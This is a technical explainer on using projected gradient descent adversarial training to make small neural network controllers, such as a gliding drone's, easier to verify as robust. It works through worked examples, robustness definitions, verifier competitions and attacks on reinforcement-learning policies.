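# Adversarial Training with Projected Gradient Descent for Verified Robustness of Neural Network Controllers

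## Neural network controllers and what it means to verify their robustness

A neural network controller is a trained function that reads the measured state of a machine, such as the angle and speed of a pendulum, and outputs a command, such as a motor torque. Engineers use these controllers when the machine's physics is hard to model, or when collecting data is easier than writing equations. But a network can perform well in simulation and still react badly to a slightly wrong sensor reading, and no number of test runs can cover every possible reading. Verification instead uses a program to try to prove that a property holds for every input in a region. Adversarial training comes earlier and changes the network itself, by training it on the worst input errors that a search can find. The usual search is projected gradient descent (PGD), which follows the gradient towards a worse result while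 keeping the error within a permitted range. Researchers combine the two methods in the hope that adversarial training will also let the verifier prove more about the network.

### A glider in a feedback loop

Kessler, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control*, simulated a centimetre-scale drone modelled on the winged seed of the Javan cucumber. The drone steers by shifting its centre of mass, and its task is to stay near a straight line that descends at 45 degrees. Every half second, the network receives six numbers describing the drone's state: two velocities, the rate of rotation, the pitch angle, and the horizontal and vertical position. It then outputs a new offset for the centre of mass. The offset changes the forces of the air on the wing, so the next state the network receives depends partly on its own previous output. Control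 engineers call the physical part of the system the plant, and the network and plant together the closed loop.

*Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) defines a layer as a matrix of weights, a vector of constants and an activation function. The layer multiplies its input by the matrix, adds the constants and applies the function. Much verification work assumes the ReLU function, max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The drone's network has three hidden layers of 6, 4 and 1 ReLU units, which is tiny compared with an image classifier with millions of weights.

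Kessler and colleagues trained the network by behaviour cloning, in which a network is fitted to reproduce the recorded commands of an existing controller. Their "teacher" was a hand-tuned PID controller, a standard formula that reacts to the tracking error, its accumulated sum and its rate of change. They recorded 24 commands from each of its nine simulated flights. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark in which a network steers a simple model of a car after learning from a different kind of teacher, a model predictive controller, which plans ahead by solving an optimisation problem. A weakness of cloning is that the data cover only the states that the teacher visited, and the fit puts little constraint on what the network does between those states. The main alternative is reinforcement learning, where the network tries out commands, usually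 in simulation, and training favours those that earn a higher score.

### Input errors and the ε-ball

A controller never receives the true state as input. Everett (2021), in *Neural Network Verification in Control*, lists sensor noise, imperfect state estimates, unknown initial conditions and deliberate attacks as sources of error at the network's input. He also cites several studies in which small uncertainties that were absent during training badly degraded the performance of learned controllers.

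To prove anything, a verifier needs an exact set of possible errors. The usual choice is the ε-ball in the maximum norm. For a point x\*, it contains every input x whose largest single deviation is at most ε:

‖x − x\*‖ = maxᵢ |xᵢ − x\*ᵢ| ≤ ε

Despite the name, this set is a box. Each of the drone's six inputs may be wrong by up to ε in either direction, in any combination.

Using one ε for all inputs makes sense only if the inputs share a scale, and raw physical quantities do not. In the drone's data, the pitch angle runs from −0.93 to −0.07 radians, while the horizontal position runs from 0.48 to 41.7. An ε of 0.01 in raw units would cover 1.2% of the pitch range on either side of a point but only 0.02% of the position range. A search for damaging errors would therefore have nearly fifty times more room in pitch than in position, purely because of the units. Kessler and colleagues avoided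 this by mapping every input to the range from 0 to 1, so that an ε of 0.01 stands for about half a degree of pitch and 0.4 units of position.

This is still a convention. It treats errors as equal when they are the same fraction of the range in the training data, but a real position sensor and a real gyroscope each have their own error sizes. Verification programs may also not support scaled inputs. One of the two used in the drone study did not, so the researchers had to build the scaling into the network as extra layers at its start and end.

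### Standard and Lipschitz robustness

Casadio, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property*, sorted the competing definitions of robustness, and the drone study uses two of them. Write f for the network. Standard robustness at x\* requires that

for every x with ‖x − x\*‖ ≤ ε: ‖f(x) − f(x\*)‖ ≤ δ

where δ is the largest acceptable change in the output. Lipschitz robustness requires that

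for every x with ‖x − x\*‖ ≤ ε: ‖f(x) − f(x\*)‖ ≤ L · ‖x − x\*‖

for some constant L. Standard robustness grants the same allowance everywhere in the ball. Lipschitz robustness ties the allowance to distance, so a very small input error may cause only a very small change in the command.

The Lipschitz condition implies the standard one with δ = Lε. Any x in the ball lies at most ε from x\*, so the output changes by at most L · ‖x − x\*‖ ≤ Lε. If L is 2 and ε is 0.01, no input in the ball can change the command by more than 0.02.

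The converse fails, and a network with two ReLU units is enough to see it. Take

f(x) = ReLU(1000x) − ReLU(1000x − 0.1)

around x\* = 0, with ε = 0.1. The output is 0 for negative x, climbs to 0.1 by the time x reaches 0.0001, and stays there. It never moves by more than 0.1, so standard robustness holds with δ = 0.1. The matching Lipschitz constant would be δ/ε = 1, but at x = 0.0001 the output has already moved a thousand times further than that allows. Casadio and colleagues make the stronger point that for some functions no L works at all, because violations can sit arbitrarily close to x\*. A ReLU network cannot go quite that far: it consists of finitely many linear pieces, so some finite L always exists. It may be uselessly large. In a control loop the distinction has practical weight, since most sensor noise is small, and a controller with a steep step like this one could pass a test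 of standard robustness and still switch its command back and forth on noise of one part in ten thousand.

The stronger property is also much harder to establish. Casadio and colleagues trained eight small image classifiers in various ways, some specifically for Lipschitz robustness, and checked them with the verifier Marabou. None satisfied the Lipschitz condition at any test image.

Both definitions compare the output with f(x\*), the network's output at the centre of the ball, and not with the correct command. Casadio and colleagues prefer this because it separates robustness from accuracy. The drawback is that a network that always outputs the same command counts as perfectly robust, even though it is useless as a controller.

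For image classifiers, the usual property is that the class with the highest score stays the same throughout the ball. The scores can change considerably as long as the same class stays highest, so the label supplies a natural threshold. Some controllers also choose among discrete options. ACAS Xu, a family of aircraft collision-avoidance networks that verification researchers have long used as a test case, picks one of five turn advisories. The drone's network outputs a number instead, so someone has to decide how much that number may change. The acceptable change may vary from state to state, which a single δ cannot express. In the drone study, an offset above 0.187 pitches the glider down and one below it pitches the glider up, so a change of a few thousandths reverses the command near that value but hardly matters elsewhere.

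### Proofs, counterexamples and timeouts

A verification query consists of a network, an input region, a required property of the output and, in practice, a time limit. It has three possible outcomes: a proof that the property holds for every input in the region, a counterexample (a concrete input in the region that violates the property), or no answer, because time ran out or the method was too coarse to decide. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, label these outcomes "verified", "falsified" and "unknown". When the result is "unknown", the property has been neither proved nor disproved and may well be true.

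A complete verifier would settle every query given unlimited time. An incomplete one uses a simplified over-estimate of what the network can output, called a relaxation, and cannot settle the query when the over-estimate is too loose. α,β-CROWN, the verifier that Li and colleagues describe, combines both ideas. It first computes quick linear bounds on the output. If these do not decide the query, it uses branch and bound, which splits the problem into smaller pieces and bounds each again, handling tens of thousands of pieces at once on a graphics processor.

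Exact answers take a lot of computation because of the ReLU units. Each unit is either on (its input is positive) or off. If the state of every unit is fixed, the network becomes a linear function, which standard optimisation handles quickly. But n units allow up to 2ⁿ on-off patterns, which is 2,048 for the drone's eleven hidden units and around 10⁹⁰ for the 300 neurons of an ACAS Xu network. Good solvers skip most patterns. Guy Katz and colleagues described one such solver in *Reluplex* (2017). According to *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019), the solver keeps a trial value for every variable and repairs violated ReLU constraints one by one. If no violation remains, it has found a counterexample.

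Almost certainly, no method can always avoid the search, because verifying ReLU networks is NP-hard. A fast method that worked for every network would also solve a large class of problems for which nobody has a fast method. Verification is this hard because a network can encode a logic puzzle. Each input, between 0 and 1, stands for a true-or-false variable. For the condition "a or b or not c", the unit ReLU(c − a − b) outputs 1 if the condition is false and 0 if it is true. To rule out in-between inputs, the network also includes the term ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1) for each variable x, which is zero only at x = 0 and x = 1. The network's output is the sum of all these terms, so it can reach zero only if some assignment satisfies every condition. Proving that the output stays above zero therefore means proving that the puzzle has no solution. The annual verification competition includes test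 networks built on this principle, as Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*.

Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, repaired flaws in the original hardness proof and showed that the problem is hard even for networks with one hidden layer and one output. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) extends this result to any input region that contains an open set, so verification is hard in the worst case even over a tiny ε-ball. Typical cases are easier because most units stay on or stay off for every input in a small ball, which leaves few activation patterns to check.

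### Checking the network or checking the loop

Standard and Lipschitz robustness are properties of the network alone, and tools such as Marabou and α,β-CROWN check them. These checks don't model the physics, so their results have no time limit, and the property holds whenever the machine is in the tested region. But the results don't show whether the glider stays near its line, because that also depends on the plant, which can amplify a tiny change in the command if it is unstable or absorb a large one if it is stable.

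CORA, a MATLAB toolbox from the Technical University of Munich, checks the closed loop by reachability analysis. It starts from a set of possible initial states, over-estimates the commands the network could give for that set, over-estimates the states those commands could lead to by the next control step, and repeats this with the new set. If no set along the way includes an unsafe state, the system is safe for that period. In one of the benchmarks in Sasaki and colleagues' report, a car ahead brakes suddenly and the verifier must show that the car behind keeps a safe distance for five seconds. The network issues a command every tenth of a second, so the verifier must repeat the procedure fifty times. As Everett stresses, the network's outputs influence its next inputs, so the over-estimation error compounds. The initial sets are therefore narrow. For example, the rear car's starting speed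 varies only from 30 to 30.2. Four tools took part in this closed-loop competition in 2026 (CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach), and its organisers deliberately do not rank them.

The division between the two kinds of tool is now less strict. Li and colleagues show that α,β-CROWN accepts almost any function written as a chain of elementary operations, including the equations of the plant. It can therefore check properties of the control loop, such as whether a measure of distance from the target falls over one control step from every state in a region.

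### How good the verifiers are

The yearly competition gives the best picture of tools that check networks alone. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that α,β-CROWN came first, with 1,493 proofs and 1,082 counterexamples in the main track. It won again in July 2026, settling 3,164 of 3,373 queries with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The main track had grown from 16 benchmarks to 24, so the higher totals do not measure progress. A verifier that its developers had created in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code came second, settling 3,108 queries.

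SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry, runs a PGD search for counterexamples and then tries one round of bounds, with no splitting. It found 1,007 counterexamples to the winner's 1,182, but only 544 proofs to the winner's 1,982. On these benchmarks, gradient search finds most of the violations that any entry finds, and the strong verifiers' lead comes mainly from proofs.

Verifiers also make mistakes. The organisers counted one incorrect or unsupported answer from α,β-CROWN in 2026 and 94 from NeuralSAT, which came fourth. In 2025 Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples that, because of rounding, violated the property on one machine but not on another. The 2026 rules accept a counterexample that misses the output condition by up to 0.0001 but do not let it overturn another tool's proof, and Ladner and colleagues concede that the answer in such borderline cases depends on the hardware.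 Marabou, which both the drone study and Casadio and colleagues used, appears in neither year's results, so it is hard to judge how it now compares with other verifiers.

### The verification success rate

Studies that compare training methods usually reduce all this to one number. The verification success rate is the share of tested points at which the verifier proves the property, for a given ε and tolerance. An attack yields a different number, the empirical robustness: the share of points at which the search finds no violation. As long as the verifier makes no mistakes, the truth lies between the two:

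share proved ≤ share truly robust ≤ share that survives the attack

The gap consists of points with neither a proof nor a counterexample. How much the upper figure can overstate robustness depends on the search for counterexamples. When Casadio and colleagues sampled random inputs from each ball, standard robustness appeared to hold 100% of the time. For the two networks with ordinary training, verification with Marabou showed that it held at no more than 0.5% of the images.

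Two success rates are comparable only if they were computed with the same points, ε, tolerance, time limit and verifier. Published figures often differ on several of these. Casadio and colleagues computed their rates on test images, while Kessler and colleagues used the training points, where a network should do better. The drone study also sets its tolerance to a constant divided by ε, so increasing ε makes the test stricter by both enlarging the ball and reducing the tolerance.

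A verifier's time limit can affect which of two networks appears more robust. Ladner and colleagues give figures for two image classifiers, one wider than the other, that α,β-CROWN checked at the same ε with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. It proved 66.0% of images robust and correctly classified for the narrower network and 60.3% for the wider one, but it ran out of time on 6.6% and 14.3% of images, respectively. If all of those images were robust, the figures would be 72.6% and 74.6%, putting the wider network ahead.

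## How PGD adversarial training is applied to a controller

Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights until its average error on the recorded data is small. Adversarial training sets a stricter goal: the error should also be small at the worst input within ε of each recorded one. With θ for the weights, the goal is to

minimise over θ the average over (x, y) of [ max over x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε of loss(f_θ(x′), y) ]

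For a cloned controller, x is a recorded state, y is the teacher's command in that state, and x′ is a false reading of x. Adversarial training is a min-max problem. The inner maximisation is an attack on the current network, and the outer minimisation trains the network against that attack.

In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) made this the standard method for image classifiers. They took the min-max form from robust optimisation, where they trace it back to the statistician Abraham Wald, and the attack from earlier work on adversarial images. They then gave evidence that the combination works. The loss has many separate local maxima within a single ball, so a search could stop at one well below the highest. But when they ran the search from 100,000 random starting points around the same image, the maxima it reached all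 had nearly the same loss. They conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better, though they could not rule out isolated higher maxima. Under the strongest attacks they tried, their best network for handwritten digits classified more than 89% of images correctly. For CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the figure was 46%.

### The search, step by step

For each training pair (x, y), the algorithm runs as follows:

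1. Pick a random starting point x′ in the ε-ball around x.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which shows how the loss would change if each input number rose slightly.
3. Keep only the sign of each component, and move every input by a fixed step α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Project: return any input that now differs from the recorded value by more than ε to the nearest permitted value.
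5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times.
6. Optionally, restart from other random points and keep the x′ with the highest loss.
7. Update the weights to lower the loss at x′ instead of at x.

In one line, steps 2 to 4 are

x′ ← Π( x′ + α · sign(∇ loss(f_θ(x′), y)) )

where Π is the projection. The name says "descent" although the search climbs, because climbing the loss is the same as descending its negative. Taking the sign suits the box shape of the ball. Each input has its own allowance of ε, and for a function that is close to linear the worst point is a corner, where every input has used its allowance in full. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), an older attack, takes a single step of size ε.

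The weight update in step 7 treats x′ as fixed data. This works if x′ is the worst point, because a small change in the weights then changes the worst-case loss in about the same way as the loss at x′. If the search stopped at a point with lower loss, the update may not reduce the worst-case loss.

### A worked example

For example, suppose a controller with two inputs and one ReLU unit computes f(x) = ReLU(2x₁ − x₂). The recorded state is x = (0.5, 0.4), the recorded command is 0.6, ε is 0.1, the step size is 0.05 and the loss is the squared error. At x, the output is 2 × 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.6, which matches the recorded command. The squared error and its gradient are both zero there, so a search starting at x would never move.

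Suppose instead that the random start is offset from x by (0.02, 0). The output there is 0.64, and the gradient of the squared error is 2 × 0.04 × (2, −1) = (0.16, −0.08). The step uses only the signs of the gradient, so it raises the first input by 0.05 and lowers the second by 0.05. A second such step brings the offset to (0.12, −0.10), and the projection reduces the first component to 0.10.

| Offset from x | Output | Squared error |
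|---|---|---|
| (0.02, 0) | 0.64 | 0.0016 |
| (0.07, −0.05) | 0.79 | 0.0361 |
| (0.10, −0.10) | 0.90 | 0.0900 |

The final output is 0.3 above the target. No point in the ball gives a larger error, because changing each input by at most 0.1 changes 2x₁ − x₂ by at most 0.1 × (2 + 1) = 0.3. The opposite corner, with offset (−0.10, 0.10), gives an equally large error, since the output there is 0.3, which is 0.3 below the target.

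Training then updates the controller's weights. The controller is ReLU(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂) with weights (2, −1), and the learning rate is 0.1. At the attacked input (0.6, 0.3), the gradient with respect to the weights is 2 × 0.3 × (0.6, 0.3) = (0.36, 0.18), so the weights become (1.964, −1.018). The output at x drops to 0.575, which is too low, and the worst case is now at the opposite corner. After an attack there and a second update, the weights are about (1.990, −0.986). The output at x returns to 0.601, and the largest change that an input error can cause falls from 0.300 to 0.298. This pair of rounds has little effect, but training repeats such rounds thousands of times.

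### What changes when the output is a number

Image classifiers usually train on cross-entropy, a loss that grows as the network assigns less probability to the correct class. A drone controller has no classes, so Kessler and colleagues replaced cross-entropy with root-mean-square error (RMSE) and changed the other parts of the algorithm that relied on discrete classes.

This change of loss affects the attack because a well-fitted controller's error can be zero, as in the example above, and the search then depends on its random start. Cross-entropy never quite reaches zero, so it nearly always provides a search direction.

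For a controller, unlike an image classifier, the target y may not be correct throughout the perturbation ball. A photograph of a cat with slightly altered pixels is still a photograph of a cat, so its label stays correct. But if a drone's pitch reading rises by 0.01, the sensor may be wrong, or the drone may really have pitched by that much, in which case a slightly different command is correct. Training with the same y throughout the ball treats every such change as sensor error.

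Kessler and colleagues wanted Lipschitz robustness, so they went a step further than replacing the loss. In each pass through the data, their algorithm finds an attack point x′ for every training point x, computes the slope between the two, and adds the largest slope to the ordinary error:

loss = RMSE + max over training points of |f(x′) − f(x)| / ‖x′ − x‖

In the worked example, the slope is 0.3 / 0.1 = 3. Penalising the slope pushes the network towards commands that change gently around every recorded state.

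This loss has a weakness because the search looks for the largest error, which need not lie where the slope is steepest. Take the function ReLU(1000x) − ReLU(1000x − 0.1) around x = 0. A search that ends at x = 0.1 has found the largest error, but the slope computed from that point is 1, while the true slope near zero is 1,000. The penalty can therefore miss the kind of steep step that Lipschitz robustness is meant to exclude.

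The same search can maximise other quantities, such as the violation of a logical rule over a large box of states or the violation of a stability condition.

### The expected price in accuracy

Kessler and colleagues expected the smoother controller to lose some accuracy. For a linear controller with weights w, the inner maximum has an exact form that shows why:

max of squared error = ( |f(x) − y| + ε‖w‖₁ )²

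where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the sizes of the weights. The formula gives (0 + 0.1 × 3)² = 0.09 for the worked example. Training can lower this quantity by fitting the data better or by making the weights smaller, and the two aims can conflict.

How much accuracy and robustness conflict depends on the data. Suppose that the right command for state x is 2x, that the recorded states are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that the controller is a straight line. If the recorded commands are exact, adversarial training still chooses a slope of 2 for any ε up to 0.25 and loses no accuracy. But if the commands scatter by 0.1 to either side of 2x, adversarial training at ε = 0.1 chooses a slope of about 1.78, so the controller reacts 11% too weakly. Ordinary training would still choose 2. The drone's data probably contain such scatter, because the PID teacher reacts to the accumulated tracking error,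 which is not among the network's six inputs. The same state can therefore be recorded with different commands.

The slope penalty has a much stronger effect in this example. A line of slope a, between 0 and 2, has an RMSE of 0.29 × (2 − a) on the exact data, and the penalty adds a. Reducing the slope by 1 raises the RMSE by 0.29 but lowers the penalty by 1, so the total is lowest at slope zero, where the controller is perfectly robust but useless. The correct controller has the lowest total only if the slope term carries a weight below 0.29, and Kessler and colleagues describe an unweighted sum. Their network did not necessarily reach that extreme, since training stops after a limited number of passes and the penalty includes only the slopes that the attack finds. Still, the balance between the two terms seems worth tuning.

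Network size also matters. Mądry and colleagues found that classifiers needed considerably more capacity to withstand strong attacks than to classify clean images, and the drone's network has only eleven hidden units.

Wong, Schneider and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Network Virtual Sensors for Fuel Injection Quantities with Provable Performance Specifications*, measured how robust training affects accuracy on a comparable regression task. Their network has 32 hidden units and estimates how much fuel has entered an engine, for use in the engine's controller. Robust training raised its mean relative error on clean data from 6.61% to 10.78%. They used certified training, which minimises a computed bound on the worst error over the whole ball, and used PGD only for testing. PGD training might therefore raise the error by less or more.

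### Reinforcement learning: attacks without a correct command

In behaviour cloning, the attack can maximise the error between the controller's command and the correct one, which is available for every recorded state. Reinforcement learning provides only rewards, so the attack needs a different quantity to maximise.

Many reinforcement-learning methods train two networks. The actor π maps a state to a command, and the critic Q(s, a) estimates the total future reward of giving command a in state s. An attack can use the critic to search for a false reading s′, close to the true state s, that minimises Q(s, π(s′)). The critic's first argument is still s because the false reading changes the actor's command but not the machine's current state.

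*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Attacks* (Pattanaik, Liu and colleagues, 2017) compares three ways of searching. The "naive" attack draws random readings near s and keeps the one with the lowest critic value. The "gradient-based" attack computes one gradient, tries random step lengths along it, and keeps the reading with the lowest value. The third attack takes many gradient steps and is the closest to PGD. On two toy tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and driving an underpowered car up a hill, the gradient-based attack did the most damage and the multi-step attack, surprisingly, did less than random sampling. One likely reason is that the multi-step attack kept whichever point it ended on, while the other two checked every candidate. The tasks also have only four and two state variables, respectively, so random samples cover the ball well.

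Pattanaik and colleagues then continued training ordinarily trained policies, using the gradient-based attack to perturb their observations. Later studies often use this procedure as the "adversarial training" baseline, but it computes one gradient per attack, so it is not PGD as Mądry and colleagues define it.

In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) found a flaw in the earlier attack's gradient. The attack follows the gradient of Q(s′, π(s′)), which has the false state s′ in both slots, so it partly searches for states that are bad in themselves. For a pendulum, it would drift towards readings in which the pendulum is already falling, even if the controller's response to those readings is harmless. Zhang and colleagues held the true state fixed in the first slot, took several projected steps, and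 found the corrected attack more successful.

Critic attacks are also limited by the quality of the critic. Some popular methods, such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO), don't learn Q, only the value V(s) of being in a state. Zhang and colleagues had to use an attack that minimises V(s′) instead, and they acknowledge that this repeats the confusion between a bad state and a bad response. When they trained PPO with this attack at every step on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the reward without any attack fell from 3,168 to 6. The poor attack may explain part of that drop, but the reward also fell, from 3,302 to 973, for DDPG, which does learn Q.

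Their alternative drops the critic and maximises the change in the command:

max over s′ with ‖s′ − s‖ ≤ ε of ‖π(s′) − π(s)‖

Zhang and colleagues call this the maximal action difference (MAD) attack. It compares the network's output at the perturbed state s′ with its output at the true state s, as the definition of standard robustness does, so it needs neither a label nor a critic. At s′ = s, the difference and the gradient of its square are both zero, so PGD cannot move from that starting point, as in the worked example. They avoid this problem by using multi-step PGD with random noise added to every step.

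The largest change in command that the search finds can also serve as a training penalty. The policy then collects its experience from true readings, and the training loss adds a multiple of this change, computed around each visited state. In the procedure of Pattanaik and colleagues, by contrast, the machine carries out the commands the policy gives in response to false readings, and the policy learns from the resulting flights. Zhang and colleagues also trained a version that replaces the search with a relaxation, which gives an upper bound on the change. That version is certified training, so its results provide little evidence about PGD.

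A theorem motivates the penalty. It states that the reward an attacker can take away is at most α times the largest shift in the policy's action probabilities, where

α = 2 · [1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] · (largest reward in one step)

and γ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. With the common value γ = 0.99, α is about 19,800 times the largest reward. But no attack can cost more than 200 times the largest reward, because the discounted total always lies between plus and minus 100 times it. The theorem therefore says something new only if the action probabilities shift by less than about 1%. It is a reason to keep the shift small, and much too loose to serve as a guarantee.

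If the policy chooses among a few discrete actions, the task looks more like classification. Zhang and colleagues treat the action chosen at the true state as the correct label and run ordinary PGD on the cross-entropy. *Certifying Safety in Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial Perturbation Attacks* (Wu, Sibai and Vorobeychik, 2022) includes a baseline for simulated highway driving in which PGD alters the camera image to lower the estimated values of the actions the policy prefers.

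| Attack | What it makes worse | How it searches | Described by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Critic's value of the command | Best of several random samples | Pattanaik and colleagues |
| Gradient-based | Critic's value of the command | One gradient direction, random step lengths | Pattanaik and colleagues |
| Corrected critic attack | Critic's value at the true state | Multi-step PGD | Zhang and colleagues |
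| Maximal action difference | Change in the command | Multi-step PGD with noise | Zhang and colleagues |
| Attack on action values | Values of the preferred actions | PGD | Wu and colleagues |

In *Training Verifiably Robust Agents Using Set-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wendl, Koller and colleagues (2024) trained comparison policies with the naive, gradient-based and MAD attacks. They note that gradient-based methods in this field typically take a single FGSM step. Control policies described as "adversarially trained" may therefore have been trained with random sampling, a single gradient step or full PGD, so readers have to check which method was used.

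### Settings that matter

The most defensible training radius is based on sensor noise. Wong and colleagues allowed errors of 1% on one sensor and 0.1% on another, matching the noise levels they had observed. Most studies instead use a single round number. Wendl and colleagues trained at 0.1, and Wu and colleagues at 1/255 to 3/255 of the pixel range. Zhang and colleagues used 1/255 for Atari games and, for simulated robots, values from 0.05 for a walker to 1.5 for an arm. These figures aren't directly comparable because the inputs are scaled differently.

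If the radius ε is too large, the training targets conflict. Once ε exceeds half the distance between two recorded states, their balls overlap, and any output in the overlap must differ from at least one of the two commands by at least half the difference between them.

PGD's steps must together be able to cover 2ε, the distance from one side of the ball to the other. Wong and colleagues used ten steps of 0.25ε, or 2.5ε in total. Their network was small enough for an exact solver to compute the true worst case, which makes this one of the few direct checks of PGD on a regression network. For the network with ordinary training, PGD raised the mean relative error from 6.61% to 43.88%, close to the true worst case of 45.63%. Random noise within the same limits raised it only to 8.76%.

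Zhang and colleagues also found ten steps sufficient for their penalty. Attacking their most robust Atari agents with 50 steps instead of ten did not lower the reward further. In a small ball where no ReLU unit switches on or off, the network is linear, so even a single large step can reach the worst corner, but extra steps help when units do switch.

Each attack step also adds training time because it needs another forward and backward pass through the network. For ten training episodes of Hopper, Wendl and colleagues measured 45 seconds with ordinary training, 70 with the gradient-based attack and 134 with MAD. Training time doesn't grow in proportion to the number of steps because much of it goes into simulating the robot.

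**Restarts.** ReLU networks have flat regions in which the search gets stuck. The controller from the worked example shows this at x = (0.2, 0.45), with a target of 0 and ε = 0.1. The unit's input is −0.05, so the unit is off and the output is correctly 0. Five in eight random starts land where the unit is still off, and the search never moves because the gradient there is zero. The other three in eight lead to the corner (0.3, 0.35), where the output is 0.25. A single start therefore misses the worst case 63% of the time, five starts about 10%, and ten starts less than 1%. The drone's network is prone to this problem because its last hidden layer is a single ReLU unit, and the output is constant wherever that unit is off. Kessler and colleagues don't give a radius, step count or number of restarts when they describe their training, so it is hard to judge how strong their attack was.

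**Weight of the robust loss.** Mądry and colleagues train on attacked inputs alone. Others mix the two losses:

λ · ordinary loss + (1 − λ) · robust loss

Wong and colleagues set λ to 0.8 and applied the robust part only to large fuel quantities, where accuracy matters most. The error on clean data was 6.53%, no worse than with ordinary training, but the network lost most of its robustness at small quantities. In reinforcement learning, the right weight varies widely. Zhang and colleagues searched between 0.003 and 1 for PPO, and between 0.1 and 1,000 for DDPG, depending on the task. The result of a comparison between training methods can easily depend on how carefully the researchers tuned the weight for each method.

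**Gradual increase of ε.** At the start of training, the network has learned nothing, and a strong attack can dominate the loss. The network may then reduce the loss fastest by making its output nearly constant, and it may not recover from this. Many researchers therefore begin with a small ε. Wu and colleagues trained for 40,000 steps, raising ε linearly over the first 25,000 and then holding it at its target. Certified training uses the same technique. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics and Controllers* (2026) describes a schedule for both the perturbation size and the length of the simulated run, to keep early training stable.

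## Why training against attacks may or may not make proofs easier

PGD training acts directly on the share of points that survive an attack, which is the upper limit on true robustness, and not on the verification success rate, which is the lower limit. Qin, Dvijotham and colleagues (2019), in *Verification of Non-Linear Specifications for Neural Networks*, use the gap between these limits to judge a verifier: the narrower it is, the fewer true cases the verifier can have failed to prove. For the same points, radius and tolerance,

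share proved = share that survives the attack − violations the attack missed − proofs the verifier failed to find

PGD training can raise the share that survives and still lower the share proved, if it makes enough proofs fail.

The argument for expecting both to rise has three steps: the attack comes close to the worst input in the ball, lowering the loss there flattens the network's output across the ball, and a verifier can bound a flat function more easily than a steep one. Each step holds in some settings and fails in others, and most of the evidence comes from image classifiers.

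### How close attacks come to the worst case

On the small fuel-sensor network, PGD came within two percentage points of the exact worst-case error, but it can do worse on other networks. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) gives an example in which a small network still classified a handwritten eight correctly after a PGD attack with 200 steps and ten restarts. An exhaustive search found a permitted change that made the network classify it as a two.

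In *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*, Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2018) provide data on how often this happens. They trained classifiers on MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits, using PGD and extra measures that make verification easier. They then ran a 40-step attack and an exact verifier on all 10,000 test images. The attack gives one upper limit on the share of images for which a classifier is truly robust, and the verifier's counterexamples give a second.

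| ε | Survive PGD | Upper limit from verifier | Proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 95.13% | 94.38% | 94.33% |
| 0.2 | 93.14% | 89.98% | 89.79% |
| 0.3 | 92.05% | 81.70% | 80.68% |

The attack missed violations on fewer than 1% of the images at the smallest radius and at least 10% at the largest. Attacks used during training are usually even weaker, because they have to run on every example in every pass through the data. Gowal and colleagues, for example, used seven attack steps in training and 200 in testing.

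### From a low loss to a flat function

This step is stronger for controllers than for classifiers. Suppose the controller's largest error in the ball, measured against the recorded command y, is e. Its output then stays between y − e and y + e, so it differs from the output at the centre by at most 2e. Reducing the worst error therefore gives standard robustness with δ = 2e around that training point. It does not give Lipschitz robustness, and it guarantees nothing around states missing from the training data.

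A classifier's loss does not have this flattening effect. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) prove in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* that the usual adversarial loss has no finite minimum point and approaches zero only as the correct class's lead over the others grows without limit. Multiplying all of a network's class scores by ten makes them change ten times as steeply, yet it lowers the loss on every attacked image that the network still classifies correctly. Results on images may therefore understate how much PGD training flattens a controller.

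### A flat function that is hard to bound

The claim that flat functions are easy to bound can fail even for a network with two ReLU units. Take

g(x) = ReLU(x + 0.05) − ReLU(x − 0.05)

for x between −0.1 and 0.1. The output is 0 up to x = −0.05, rises to 0.1 at x = 0.05, and stays there. Its true range is 0 to 0.1, and g(0) is 0.05. With a tolerance of 0.08, g is robust with room to spare, because its output never moves more than 0.05 from the centre.

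Interval arithmetic, the relaxation that needs the least computation, computes a lowest and highest value for each unit separately. The first unit's output lies between 0 and 0.15, and the second's between 0 and 0.05. Subtracting the second range from the first gives −0.05 to 0.15. The upper end would require x to be 0.1 in the first unit and at most 0.05 in the second. This is impossible because both units receive the same x, but interval arithmetic doesn't account for that. The computed range extends 0.1 from the centre, so the proof fails.

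A tighter relaxation keeps the connection to x. For a unit whose input z ranges from a negative value l to a positive value u, it allows any output in the triangle between ReLU(z) and the line from (l, 0) to (u, u). Qin and colleagues use this relaxation in their verifier.

| Method | Range computed for g | Furthest from 0.05 | Proof at tolerance 0.08 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 to 0.1 | 0.05 | Yes |
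| Triangle relaxation | −0.0125 to 0.1125 | 0.0625 | Yes |
| Interval arithmetic | −0.05 to 0.15 | 0.1 | No |

The triangle relaxation would fail too if the tolerance were 0.06, although g would still be robust.

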